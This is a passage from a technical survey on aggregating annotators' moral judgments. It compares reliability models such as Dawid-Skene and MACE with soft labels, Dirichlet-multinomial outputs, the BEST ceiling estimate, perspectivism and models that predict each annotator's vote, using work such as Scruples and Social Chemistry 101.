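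In a broader dataset, the same annotator's votes would count for less but wouldn't be reversed. Suppose 80 of 100 items are like the jar, and the annotator matches the label on 95% of those but rejects it on the other 20. Their overall accuracy is 0.76, so their vote on those 20 items counts about 40% as much (in log odds) as the vote of someone who matches the label 95% of the time throughout. Under MACE, a vote can never count for the opposite answer because θⱼ can't be negative, but a persistent dissenter's competence can fall to zero, at which point their votes have no effect.

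The votes alone can't show which side is wrong. If six annotators always agree with each other and four always give the opposite answer, the Dawid and Skene model fits the votes equally well whether the six are always right or the four are. The choice between the two usually depends on the fitting procedure's starting point or on an explicit assumption that annotators are right more often than not. That assumption is reasonable when annotators are applying a known rule and some of them slip, but when they are reporting their moral views, it amounts to assuming that the larger group is correct.

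### Removing spammers without removing dissenters

The approach is therefore sound in roughly two situations: when some annotators answer without reading, and when everyone applies the same written standard and makes independent mistakes, as under the prescriptive instructions that Röttger and colleagues describe. Most moral datasets probably have some careless workers, so a builder might hope to use a reliability model only to find them and leave everyone else's votes unchanged.

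Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets that included known spammers. In one, 123 people had rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and earlier quality checks had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers. The team ranked annotators by MACE's competence score and by two scores based on agreement, then removed the lowest-ranked.

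The methods often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, so their answers varied less than those of honest annotators. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. Removing more moved the average ratings away from those of the honest annotators. On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than keeping everybody.

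Fleisig and colleagues also added artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer. MACE identified all of them in the harmful-language data but did badly on the survey, probably because most of the survey questions had the same most common answer. A moral dataset full of bad behavior would have a similar problem, since a worker who clicks "wrong" every time would look competent. Attention checks and response times are a safer basis for removing people because they don't depend on agreement with other workers.

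### Reliability models on moral texts

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a variant of the Dawid and Skene model to three collections of texts. Annotators had marked which categories of moral concern each text expressed, as in the study by Mokhberian and colleagues.

| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Annotations | Agreement by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 23 | 128,454 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
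| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6 | 61,226 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News passages | 54,867 | 654 | 73,001 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

The agreement figures use a version of kappa that assumes 50% chance agreement no matter how rare a category is, so annotators can get high agreement scores on a rare category just by leaving it unmarked.

Skorski and Landowska treated each category as a yes-or-no question. Their statistical model starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. They added a language model as one more annotator and compared its estimated accuracy with that of the humans. The three main language models, all from 2025 or earlier, typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content that the statistical model estimated to be present, while humans missed 52.7%. The language models' false-alarm rate was somewhat higher,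 at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for humans.

The model can estimate that the average annotator misses more than half of the concerns present, even though the annotations are its only evidence, because it gives "yes" and "no" votes different weights. With the average human error rates, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a concern is present by 0.473/0.101, or 4.7, while a "no" multiplies them by 0.527/0.899, or 0.59, so one "yes" roughly cancels three "no" votes. The annotators who answered "no" may have overlooked something, or they may have had a narrower idea of what counts as moral language. The model would record both as the same error.

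The language models also influenced the labels they were scored against. The news passages had an average of 1.3 human annotations each, so for most of them the language model was probably one of only two voters. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review selected posts in which a language model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert mostly agreed with the language model. In one of their examples, a commenter urges someone to report a stolen cat to the police. No annotator had marked any moral concern, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. The review supports the claim that annotators miss moral content, but one expert's view of hand-picked posts can't confirm the error rates.

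Ren (2025), in *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, proposed estimating annotators' reliability while training a classifier. The method adds an annotator layer and a topic layer to BERT, an older language model. One version of the annotator layer estimates each person's leaning toward each label, and the other estimates a full confusion matrix against the hidden true label. The topic layer accounts for some moral concerns being more common in certain debates.

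About six months later, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, dropped the assumption of a hidden true label and trained a model to predict each annotator's own labels. One reason was that the 23 annotators in their tweet collection, which Skorski and Landowska also used, fall into clusters, some of which had no tweets in common. An accuracy of 80% in one cluster may therefore not be comparable to 80% in another, because each is measured against the consensus of different people. The new model predicted individual labels better than one without an annotator layer, but its most flexible version predicted the merged labels worse.

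### Weighting the moral ratings of language models

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead of human annotators. The models rated 42,501 summarized dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), under each of five moral theories. The method assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or not under a given theory, and that each model's ratings follow one bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. The EM algorithm then alternates between estimating each verdict and estimating the center and spread of each model's curves. A model has more influence when its two curves are narrow and far apart.

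Estimating the true label from annotators' reliability corrects for generous and harsh raters. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable cases an average rating of 0.55 and unacceptable ones 0.27, while GPT-4o mini's averages were 0.66 and 0.42. Given the published averages and spreads, GPT-3.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to give a rating of 0.5 to an acceptable case as to an unacceptable one. The same rating from GPT-4o mini is evidence that the case is unacceptable.

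Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, this random rater matched the combined verdict better than any real model did, presumably because its extreme ratings moved the average most. It had little effect under the reliability model, which shows that the method resists noise. A model with an unusual but coherent view of duty would be a harder test, but they didn't include one.

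They recognize the problem, writing that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, that they aim for "coherence over correctness", and that holding a plausible alternative view is different from performing poorly. But their statistics measure only distance from the consensus. When Llama 2 13B diverged from the consensus on duty-based ethics, they took this as a sign of misunderstanding and adjusted the model's representation of the word "deontology" to bring the model closer. This raised its agreement score (F1, out of 100) from 38 to 59, which shows that the model can learn the consensus but doesn't show whether it had misunderstood anything.

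### A separate truth for each group or topic

Defenders of reliability models can reply that these models need not assume a single truth for everyone. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's competence together with a separate true label for each subpopulation, so a group's shared disagreement with the others no longer counts as error. Suppose half the people judging the wedding come from each of two communities, and 80% of the first would call it wrong but only 30% of the second. Overall, 55% would call it wrong. A model with a single true label has to treat one community as unreliable. If the model has a label for each community, it can store "wrong" for the first and "not wrong" for the second, and still give little weight to careless annotators in both.

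Anthropologists reached a similar idea much earlier. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) presented a model that estimates both the right answers about a culture and how much each informant knows, using only the informants' answers. Later versions, described in *Cultural Consensus Theory* (2018), allow subgroups to have different right answers and test whether the responses support one set of right answers or more.

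In this tradition, the "true" answer is what a culture holds, which suits a descriptive label. Someone can be better or worse informed about whether their community condemns missing a wedding. But the model suits a question about the community's norm, such as "Would most people here call this wrong?" Annotators who answer "Did the narrator do something wrong?" are giving their own view, and they may reject a norm they know well.

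Builders can also estimate each annotator's reliability separately for each topic, so that an annotator who holds minority views about family still gets full weight on theft. Ren and colleagues found some support for this in two annotators who had seen similar tweets. They had similar leanings when labeling care and harm, but opposite leanings on fairness and cheating.

Splitting the annotators into groups still assumes a single true label within each group. In the wedding example, the 20% of the first community who wouldn't call the act wrong are still treated as mistaken. If every group has the same 55 to 45 split, each gets the same label and the grouping doesn't help. Smaller groups also leave fewer votes for estimating each person's accuracy. All of these models require at least a record of which annotator cast which vote, so they can't be used on a dataset released with only the vote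 totals.

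## Labels that keep the distribution of judgments

A builder who has only vote totals can turn them into a *soft label*, which records the share of votes for each answer instead of just the winning answer. If three of five annotators say missing the wedding is wrong, the soft label is 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "not wrong". This estimates the item's label distribution, which is 0.55 for "wrong" and 0.45 for "not wrong".

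### Training on shares

In training, developers adjust a model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far its probabilities for the possible answers are from the label. The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share for answer k in the label, qₖ is the model's probability for that answer, and log is the natural logarithm. A gold label is the special case in which one share is 1 and the others are 0. The two kinds of label push the model in different directions on the wedding:

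| Model's probability of "wrong" | Loss with the gold label "wrong" | Loss with a soft label of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.08 |

The loss on the gold label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label, while the loss on the soft label is lowest when the model's probability is 0.55.

Even then the loss isn't zero. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use the fact that cross-entropy has two parts:

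H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the votes and doesn't depend on the model. D(p‖q), the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote shares and is zero when they match. The entropy is 0.69 for the wedding and 0.20 for the jar, so even a model that matched the vote shares exactly would have a higher loss on the wedding than on the jar.

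Developers can get the same average effect as a soft label by training the model on one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that if each vote is drawn at random from the item's votes, the average loss equals the loss with the soft label. Suppose 55% of the votes are "wrong" and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.70. A "wrong" vote raises the model's raw score for "wrong" in proportion to 0.30, and a "not wrong" vote lowers it in proportion to 0.70. The average change is proportional to 0.55 × 0.30 − 0.45 × 0.70, or −0.15. The soft label gives the same result, 0.55 − 0.70.

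The disagreement disappears because of the majority vote, not because the model sees one answer at a time. Suppose a training set has thousands of scenarios like the wedding that the model can't tell apart. If each is labeled with a single annotator's vote, the model learns a probability of 0.55. If each is labeled with the majority vote of five annotators, it learns 0.59, and with 101 annotators it learns 0.84. Adding annotators and then merging their votes therefore makes the model more overconfident.

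### How many votes a soft label needs

The share of "wrong" votes on a panel of n annotators has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share in the population. This is the typical distance between the panel's share and the true one. For the wedding, p(1 − p) is 0.2475:

| Votes | Standard error | Chance that the panel is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 7% |
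| 8 | 0.18 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.07 | Practically none |
| 100 | 0.05 | Practically none |

With three votes, a quarter of the soft labels for such items are identical to gold labels. Five votes are better but still don't reliably distinguish the wedding from the jar. The probability of a four-to-one vote for "wrong" is 20.6% for the wedding and 20.4% for the jar, so a soft label of 0.8 from five people is hardly any evidence of which kind of item they were judging.

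Small panels do less harm in training than this suggests, because the errors on similar items partly cancel out. With 50,000 votes, collecting five on each of 10,000 training items may work better than collecting 50 on each of 1,000. Small panels do more harm in testing, because each model answer is compared with the label of one particular item.

Soft labels also keep annotators' mistakes. If a tenth of the annotators click at random, the expected share of "wrong" votes falls from 0.95 to 0.905 on the jar, but only from 0.55 to 0.545 on the wedding. Careless annotators therefore mostly make clear items look more contested than they are. Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. That may be true of the distribution in the whole population, but a panel of five gives only a noisy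 estimate of that distribution.

### What Scruples recorded

Lourie and colleagues built Scruples so that models could learn to predict how a community's verdicts divide. They split the 32,766 forum posts into 27,766 for training, 2,500 for development and 2,500 for testing. The median number of verdicts per post is eight, and the mean is 19 because a few posts attracted thousands. With eight verdicts, the estimated split on a post as divisive as the wedding has a standard error of about 0.18.

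In the development set, 54.4% of individual verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the author, 8.9% blamed nobody, 4.8% blamed everybody, and 2.1% asked for more information. Software extracted these verdicts by searching comments for the forum's abbreviations. When Lourie and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the software had found 91% of the verdicts against the author but only 78% of the requests for more information. Some of the recorded distributions therefore differ slightly from what members wrote.

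Authors often edit their posts in response to comments, and these edits could reveal the verdict to a model, so the team used the original text, which a bot on the forum saves. They collected five judgments for each of the 10,000 pairs of actions, and five more for each pair in the development and test sets to compare models with people.

### Telling an unsure model from a divided public

A model may give "wrong" a probability of 0.55 because there is good evidence that 55% of people would answer "wrong", or because there is too little evidence to predict whether nearly everyone would condemn the narrator or nearly everyone would excuse them. A standard output layer, the *softmax*, produces only one probability per answer, so its output doesn't distinguish these cases.

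Lourie and colleagues replaced it with a *Dirichlet-multinomial* layer. For each answer j, the network produces a raw score zⱼ, and the layer converts it into a positive number, αⱼ = exp(zⱼ). Together, these numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how likely each possible division of opinion is. The expected share for answer j is αⱼ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α values. This is exactly the probability that a softmax would give. The new information is in α₀, because the standard deviation of a share with expected value m is

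√(m(1 − m) / (α₀ + 1))

Three outputs with the same expected share can therefore mean quite different things:

| α for "wrong" and "not wrong" | Expected share for "wrong" | Standard deviation of that share | Chance that five votes are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 5.5 and 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 50% |

The first row describes a model that predicts with high confidence that people are split. In the last row, the model predicts that people lean heavily one way, but not which way.

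In training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed votes. For N votes, of which Yⱼ are for answer j, that probability is

P(Y) = (N! / Πⱼ Yⱼ!) × (Γ(α₀) / Γ(N + α₀)) × Πⱼ (Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The formula is easier to follow one vote at a time. The first vote is "wrong" with probability α_wrong/α₀. If it is, the second is "wrong" with probability (α_wrong + 1)/(α₀ + 1), and so on. With values of 0.55 and 0.45, one "wrong" vote raises the probability of another from 0.55 to 0.775. With 55 and 45, it rises only to 0.554.

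Training on similar stories lowers α₀ if each story's votes are one-sided but the majority differs between stories, and raises α₀ if each story's votes are evenly split. This works only with several votes per story. With one vote per story, the loss depends only on the ratio α_wrong/α₀, so training can't determine α₀ itself.

### The highest reachable score

A model can lose points even if it predicts exactly how the population divides. On items like the wedding, it would answer "wrong" and match the majority label of a five-person panel 59% of the time, while on items like the jar it would almost always match. If the test had equal numbers of each kind, the best possible accuracy would be about 80%.

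Builders don't know the population's shares, so Lourie and colleagues developed BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), which estimates this ceiling from the votes. It first fits a Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all items to describe how contested items tend to be. It then combines this distribution with each item's votes to get a range of plausible shares for that item. Finally, it averages over those ranges the score of an imaginary *oracle* that knows the true shares but not the votes.

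Suppose that before the vote, the share of the population that would say "wrong" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a three-to-two vote for "wrong", the probability that most of the population would say "wrong" is 66%. After a five-to-zero vote, it is 98%. The oracle's expected accuracy on those two items is the average, 82%.

In simulations where the true ceiling was known, BEST's error was at most 1.1% for accuracy and cross-entropy. The largest error was 3.1%, for F1 with three annotators per item. But BEST assumes that votes are independent, and forum members read each other's verdicts. If early comments influence later ones, the final split partly depends on who commented first. A model can't learn that from the story, so the real ceiling for the forum posts is probably somewhat lower than BEST's estimate.

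The main test-set results are from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with and without the new layer. *F1* combines how often the model is correct when it predicts a verdict with the share of that verdict's real cases it finds. *Macro F1* averages F1 over the possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Lower cross-entropy is better.

| | Posts: macro F1 | Posts: cross-entropy | Pairs: macro F1 | Pairs: cross-entropy |
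|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa, Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | not measured | 0.804 | not measured |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

On the posts, both versions of RoBERTa had less than half of the reachable F1 score. A model that ignored the story and always gave the forum's overall verdict frequencies would have a cross-entropy of roughly 1.13, judging by the frequencies in the development set. The better version of RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and BEST. People also scored well below BEST, probably because one person's verdict is a single draw from the distribution, whereas the oracle always picks the most common verdict.

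RoBERTa came much closer to the ceiling on the pairs than on the posts. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the posts were hard because their stories were complicated, not because the model lacked basic ethical judgments. That is plausible, although choosing between two short phrases is also an easier task than choosing among five verdicts.

### Four ways to train on the same votes

To find out whether keeping the votes helps, Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and BERT in four ways. They used the majority label, the soft label, the raw vote counts (each vote as a separate example), or the Dirichlet-multinomial layer. These are the results for the posts in the development set:

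| Training target | BERT: macro F1 | BERT: cross-entropy | RoBERTa: macro F1 | RoBERTa: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.218 | 1.081 | 0.278 | 1.043 |
| Soft label | 0.212 | 1.053 | 0.346 | 1.027 |
| Vote counts | 0.235 | 1.074 | 0.239 | 1.045 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 0.232 | 1.059 | 0.296 | 1.027 |

Soft labels had the best cross-entropy for both models, tied with the new layer for RoBERTa. With BERT, though, they were the worst of the four methods at picking the winning verdict, with an F1 slightly below that of majority labels. Raw counts did worse than majority labels with RoBERTa, probably because a post with a thousand verdicts counted 125 times as much as one with eight.

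On the pairs, where every item had five votes, soft labels and raw counts are mathematically equivalent. BERT's cross-entropy still differed by 0.004 between them (0.594 and 0.598), and its F1 by 0.003 (0.725 and 0.728). These differences must come from chance or tuning, so the soft label's 0.006 lower F1 on the posts is weak evidence against it. Its 0.028 advantage in cross-entropy there is stronger evidence in its favor.

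The comparison doesn't show that the Dirichlet-multinomial layer separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Cross-entropy evaluates only the expected shares, which a softmax also provides, and a softmax trained on soft labels did about as well. A direct test would check whether the model's predicted shares are less accurate on posts where α₀ is small.

### Newer comparisons

Researchers have since proposed many more ways to train on disagreement. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared such methods in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* and found that two of the simplest, training on soft labels and training on every annotator's vote as a separate example, worked best. It makes sense that these two would do about equally well, since Gheibi and Ghazizadeh proved that they have the same target when items have equal numbers of votes.

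Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets, none of them about morality. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed language or image model and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Task | Votes per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
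| How polite is this text? | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| What is in this ambiguous picture? | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the models' answers closer to the annotators' judgments on all three tasks, without significantly reducing accuracy on any. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the figures for the three tasks give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The models' uncertainty also matched the annotators' disagreement somewhat better. On the sentence task, the correlation between the entropy of the model's answers and the entropy of the annotators' votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low.

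The benefit of soft labels seems to depend on how much people disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found larger gains in accuracy on an ambiguous image dataset than on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that people mostly read the same way. If that holds for moral scenarios, soft labels would add little to a dataset that its builders have already filtered for agreement.

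When votes are scarce, showing the model individual votes may work slightly better than soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on 10,000 photographs with about 50 votes each. With five votes per photograph, the cross-entropy against the full distribution was 0.586 for soft labels and 0.565 when the model saw the five votes in rotation. With all the votes, the methods were about equal, at 0.510 and 0.494. Training on the majority label of all the votes gave 0.728, much worse than soft labels from only five votes. The advantage of individual votes over soft labels is less certain, because the team repeated those experiments only five times.

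The votes used for each photograph also have to vary during training. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew a new vote for each photograph on every pass through the data, the cross-entropy was 0.503. When they kept the same vote for 50 passes, it was 0.669, presumably because the model memorized those votes.

Of these experiments, the one in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) is closest to moral judgment. It used tweets and Reddit posts labeled for moral concerns, and arguments labeled for human values such as politeness, but here too the annotators did not judge whether anybody had acted wrongly. RoBERTa trained on soft labels was the best model overall. Its predicted shares were off by 0.10 to 0.12 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for RoBERTa trained on majority labels. The majority-trained version was slightly better at predicting the majority,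 with an F1 score 0.005 to 0.018 higher. It was also a strong baseline because Falk and Lapesa averaged the predictions of five copies, which makes overconfidence less likely.

Training on soft labels created a new problem, because the models stayed too uncertain about Reddit posts on which the annotators agreed. A model with the same problem on moral judgments would treat taking money from the charity jar as more debatable than people think it is.

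Falk and Lapesa also trained Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers as text. Its F1 on the tweets fell from 0.68 with majority labels to 0.46 when they trained it on every annotator's labels separately, one of the two methods that Kurniawan and colleagues recommend. Its uncertainty then had almost no relation to the annotators' disagreement. When they asked it to write how many annotators out of 30 would choose each label, its F1 was 0.79. Single votes and soft labels provably have the same target, but that doesn't guarantee that every kind of model will reach it.

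*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports more modest effects for sexism in Arabic comments. Training on soft labels or individual votes had more effect on which comments the models got right than on how closely they matched the annotators overall. The soft-label models were also poor at identifying contested comments. Their probability of ranking a random contested comment above a random unanimous one was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency method. Asking language models for a vote count didn't solve the problem, and the smaller Arabic models had more trouble producing a count than a yes or no.

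A builder can also keep the majority label but give contested items less weight. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, set the weight of an item with two possible answers to the absolute value of

log((n_yes + 1) / (n_no + 1))

where n_yes and n_no are the vote counts. A unanimous vote of five then counts about six times as much as a vote of three to two. They tested this on toxic comments and on photographs of injured turkeys, and tried related methods such as training only on the items with the largest margins. The benefits were inconsistent. Unlike a soft label, this method still trains the model toward "wrong" on the wedding, only with less force.

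### Getting a distribution from a language model

Chatbots usually give one verdict in words, so researchers who want a distribution often ask the same question many times. Russo and colleagues did this with their newer collection of posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They first had a language model rewrite the posts as ordinary dilemmas, then removed any that the model still identified as coming from the forum, which left only 7.2% of the posts. These steps make it less likely that models repeated verdicts from their training data, but the remaining dilemmas may not be typical of the forum.

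The dilemmas average about 32 human judgments each, far more than the median in Scruples, but sampling error still matters. Even if a model gave each answer exactly as often as the population does, the observed shares on an evenly split dilemma with 32 human and 32 model answers would differ by about 0.10 on average. The GPT models' average difference on such dilemmas is 0.34, so sampling error does not explain most of it.

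Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender gave slightly worse results than asking the GPT models directly. Russo and colleagues had more success by varying the values in the prompt. They sorted the values people mention in their comments into 60 groups and found that the ten most common made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' explanations but only 35.2% in people's. For each query, their method draws values at random, weighted by how often people mention each one when discussing that topic, and tells the model to consider them. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%.

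Another option is to predict each annotator's vote and then count the predicted votes. At least two teams did this in a 2025 competition to predict soft labels for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). The soft labels in the answer key came from about four to six annotators per item in most cases, so even a perfect prediction of public opinion would often have lost points.

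### Asking one person how many would agree

Collecting 50 votes costs ten times as much as collecting five. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, used a cheaper method, which was to have a single worker estimate how many people would agree. For each rule of thumb, the worker answered the question "What portion of people probably agree that...?" by choosing one of five ranges:

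| Range | Meaning | Example given to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Almost no one | Murdering people is great |
| About 5–25% | An occasional belief | Ghosts exist |
| About 50% | Controversial | It's okay to have an abortion |
| About 75–90% | A common belief | It's okay to try again when you fail |
| Over 90% | Universally true | It's bad to deliberately hurt your pets |

Workers also rated the act from very bad to very good, but they had to record the judgment expressed in the rule, even if they disagreed with it. Forbes and colleagues intended workers to mark that disagreement in the agreement question. This lets the dataset include an unpopular opinion and mark it as unpopular. But the answers mix personal disagreement with estimates of popularity, since a worker who rejects a popular rule can express this only by giving a lower estimate of how many others accept it.

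A good estimate can be more informative than a handful of votes. A worker who puts the wedding rule at "about 50%" and the jar rule at "over 90%" has distinguished the two, which five votes often fail to do. If workers' estimates were typically off by 15 percentage points, a single estimate would typically be closer to the truth about the wedding than a soft label from five votes, which has a standard error of 22 points.

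These estimates are biased, though, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a sample in which 30% of students believed in alien life with advanced technology. Those students thought about 60% of their peers agreed. According to the article, neither teaching people about the effect nor paying them well for accuracy seems to remove it. A worker's estimate for the wedding rule would therefore partly depend on whether that worker thought the narrator did wrong.

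Averaging more estimates would cancel some of this bias only if they came from people on both sides. Of the 137 workers who took part in Social Chemistry 101, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. On the 400 rules that 50 workers each judged, women, city dwellers, people with more education and residents of Democratic-leaning states gave higher estimates of agreement. These effects were small, but they show that the estimates depend partly on who makes them.

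Forbes and colleagues also multiplied the judgment rating (−2 to 2) by the agreement rating (0 to 4) for a chart. They presented the product only as an illustration, and it would make a poor label because it can give the same score to different judgments. A mildly bad act that everyone condemns gets −4 (−1 × 4), and so does a very bad act on which people are evenly split (−2 × 2).

An estimate of agreement is reasonable evidence of what someone believes their community's norm is. It can't replace votes as evidence of what the community thinks, because a whole community can be mistaken about its own opinions. Estimates may be most useful for deciding where to collect votes. If one worker estimates agreement at "about 50%" for the wedding and "over 90%" for the jar, the builder can collect 50 votes on the wedding and only a few on the jar. The votes on the wedding would also show how accurate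 the worker's estimate was.

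## Predicting individual annotators instead of one crowd verdict

A soft label records how many people gave each answer, but not who they were. Two items can therefore have the same soft label even though people divide over them in quite different ways. Suppose the population consists of a northern and a southern community of equal size. Compare the wedding with another invented item, in which the narrator moves an elderly mother into a nursing home. The wedding divides both communities 55 to 45. The nursing home divides the communities from each other:

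| | Wedding | Nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" in the whole population | 55% | 55% |
| "Wrong" in the northern community | 55% | 90% |
| "Wrong" in the southern community | 55% | 20% |
| Chance that five northerners produce the label "wrong" | 59% | 99% |
| Chance that five southerners produce the label "wrong" | 59% | 6% |
| Best accuracy in guessing a person's answer from their community | 55% | 85% |

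Vote shares also don't show whether the same people condemn both acts. If 55% condemn each one, the share who condemn both could be anything from 10% to 55%. To find out, a builder has to record which annotator cast each vote. A model trained on those records can predict how each annotator would judge a new scenario.

### Perspectivism

*Perspectivism* is the view that datasets and models should keep individual annotators' judgments instead of merging them into one truth. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) distinguish two forms. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments of each item but may still reduce them to one label, for example by majority vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgments while training and testing models. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie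 and colleagues (2024) define the weak form as collecting and analyzing unmerged labels without using them in training or testing. They also circulated a manifesto that asks builders not to publish datasets with only merged labels.

Cabitza and his coauthors reject the assumption that every item has one correct interpretation. They cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and no expert agreed with the majority diagnosis on more than 89% of them, so the majority labels didn't reproduce any one expert's judgments. Those labels could still be correct, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a majority can be right more often than any of its members. The mismatch matters more for a descriptive moral label, which can only be right or wrong about what people think.

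The two forms are rules for handling data, and a builder can follow even the strong one while believing that the wedding case has a single right answer. Cabitza and colleagues reject that belief for some phenomena, which they consider irreducible to one category. But they also expect some divergent labels to be plain errors, and they list separating these from legitimate disagreement as an open problem. They concede that their approach needs more annotators and special methods, and that models are harder to validate without a single answer key. They recommend at least 12 annotators per item for questions with two possible answers, which is more than most of the moral datasets have.

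Researchers have several ways to predict individual votes:

| Method | Input | Output | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per annotator | A text | A predicted vote from every annotator | Annotator IDs and, ideally, a thousand or more answers from each person |
| Learned annotator vectors | A text and an annotator's ID | That annotator's predicted vote | Annotator IDs; about 20 answers each can be enough if the model also learns from similar people |
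| Prompt with past answers | A text and some of a person's earlier answers | That person's predicted vote | A few answers from the person, and no training |
| Jury learning | A text and a description of the jury | A verdict, and how much it varies between juries | Annotator IDs, plus every characteristic the user wants to select by |

### A separate output for each annotator

Suppose a panel that mostly puts family first judges the wedding story, and a panel that mostly puts work first judges a nearly identical story about a sister's graduation. The labels will probably conflict, and a model trained on them can only fit the difference to details in the text, even though it comes from the panels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give this as one reason to train on each annotator's own labels.

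In the main method, the language model BERT converts a text into 768 numbers, and a separate small layer for each annotator converts those numbers into a predicted vote. BERT learns from all the votes, and each small layer learns only from its own annotator's votes. The loss for a text counts only the annotators who judged it. After training, the model can predict how every annotator would vote on any text.

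The team tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled as hate speech or not. Each post had about three votes, and each annotator had judged 4,807 posts on average. The majority of the 18 predicted votes had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 against the stored majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models took seven times as long to train and scored 53.5, presumably because each was trained only on the posts one annotator had labeled.

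Results for six emotions in Reddit comments were less clear. With all 82 annotators, the method did better than majority-label training on two emotions and worse on four. When the team kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the method did better on four and worse on two, but the ranges of scores largely overlapped. The method therefore adds little for someone who wants only majority labels, but it also predicts individual votes, which a model trained on majority labels can't do. On nearly every task, the spread of those predicted votes also tracked the annotators' real disagreement better than ordinary confidence scores did.

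### Learned annotator vectors

A builder can describe each annotator by a *vector*, a list of numbers that the model learns during training and combines with the text, instead of building an output for each person. The simplest case is one version of the annotator layer that Ren and colleagues added to BERT. The model computes a raw score for each label from the text alone, adds the annotator's number for that label, and converts the totals into probabilities.

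With two labels, a single number per annotator is enough. Suppose a strict annotator adds 1 to the log odds of "wrong" and a lenient one subtracts 1:

| | Text alone | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar: probability of "wrong" | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Wedding: probability of "wrong" | 55% | 77% | 31% |

The two annotators probably agree about the jar and disagree about the wedding, as real people do. But this version can't describe somebody who is strict about family and relaxed about money. The more flexible version can, because it gives each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the text, but it has many more numbers to learn.

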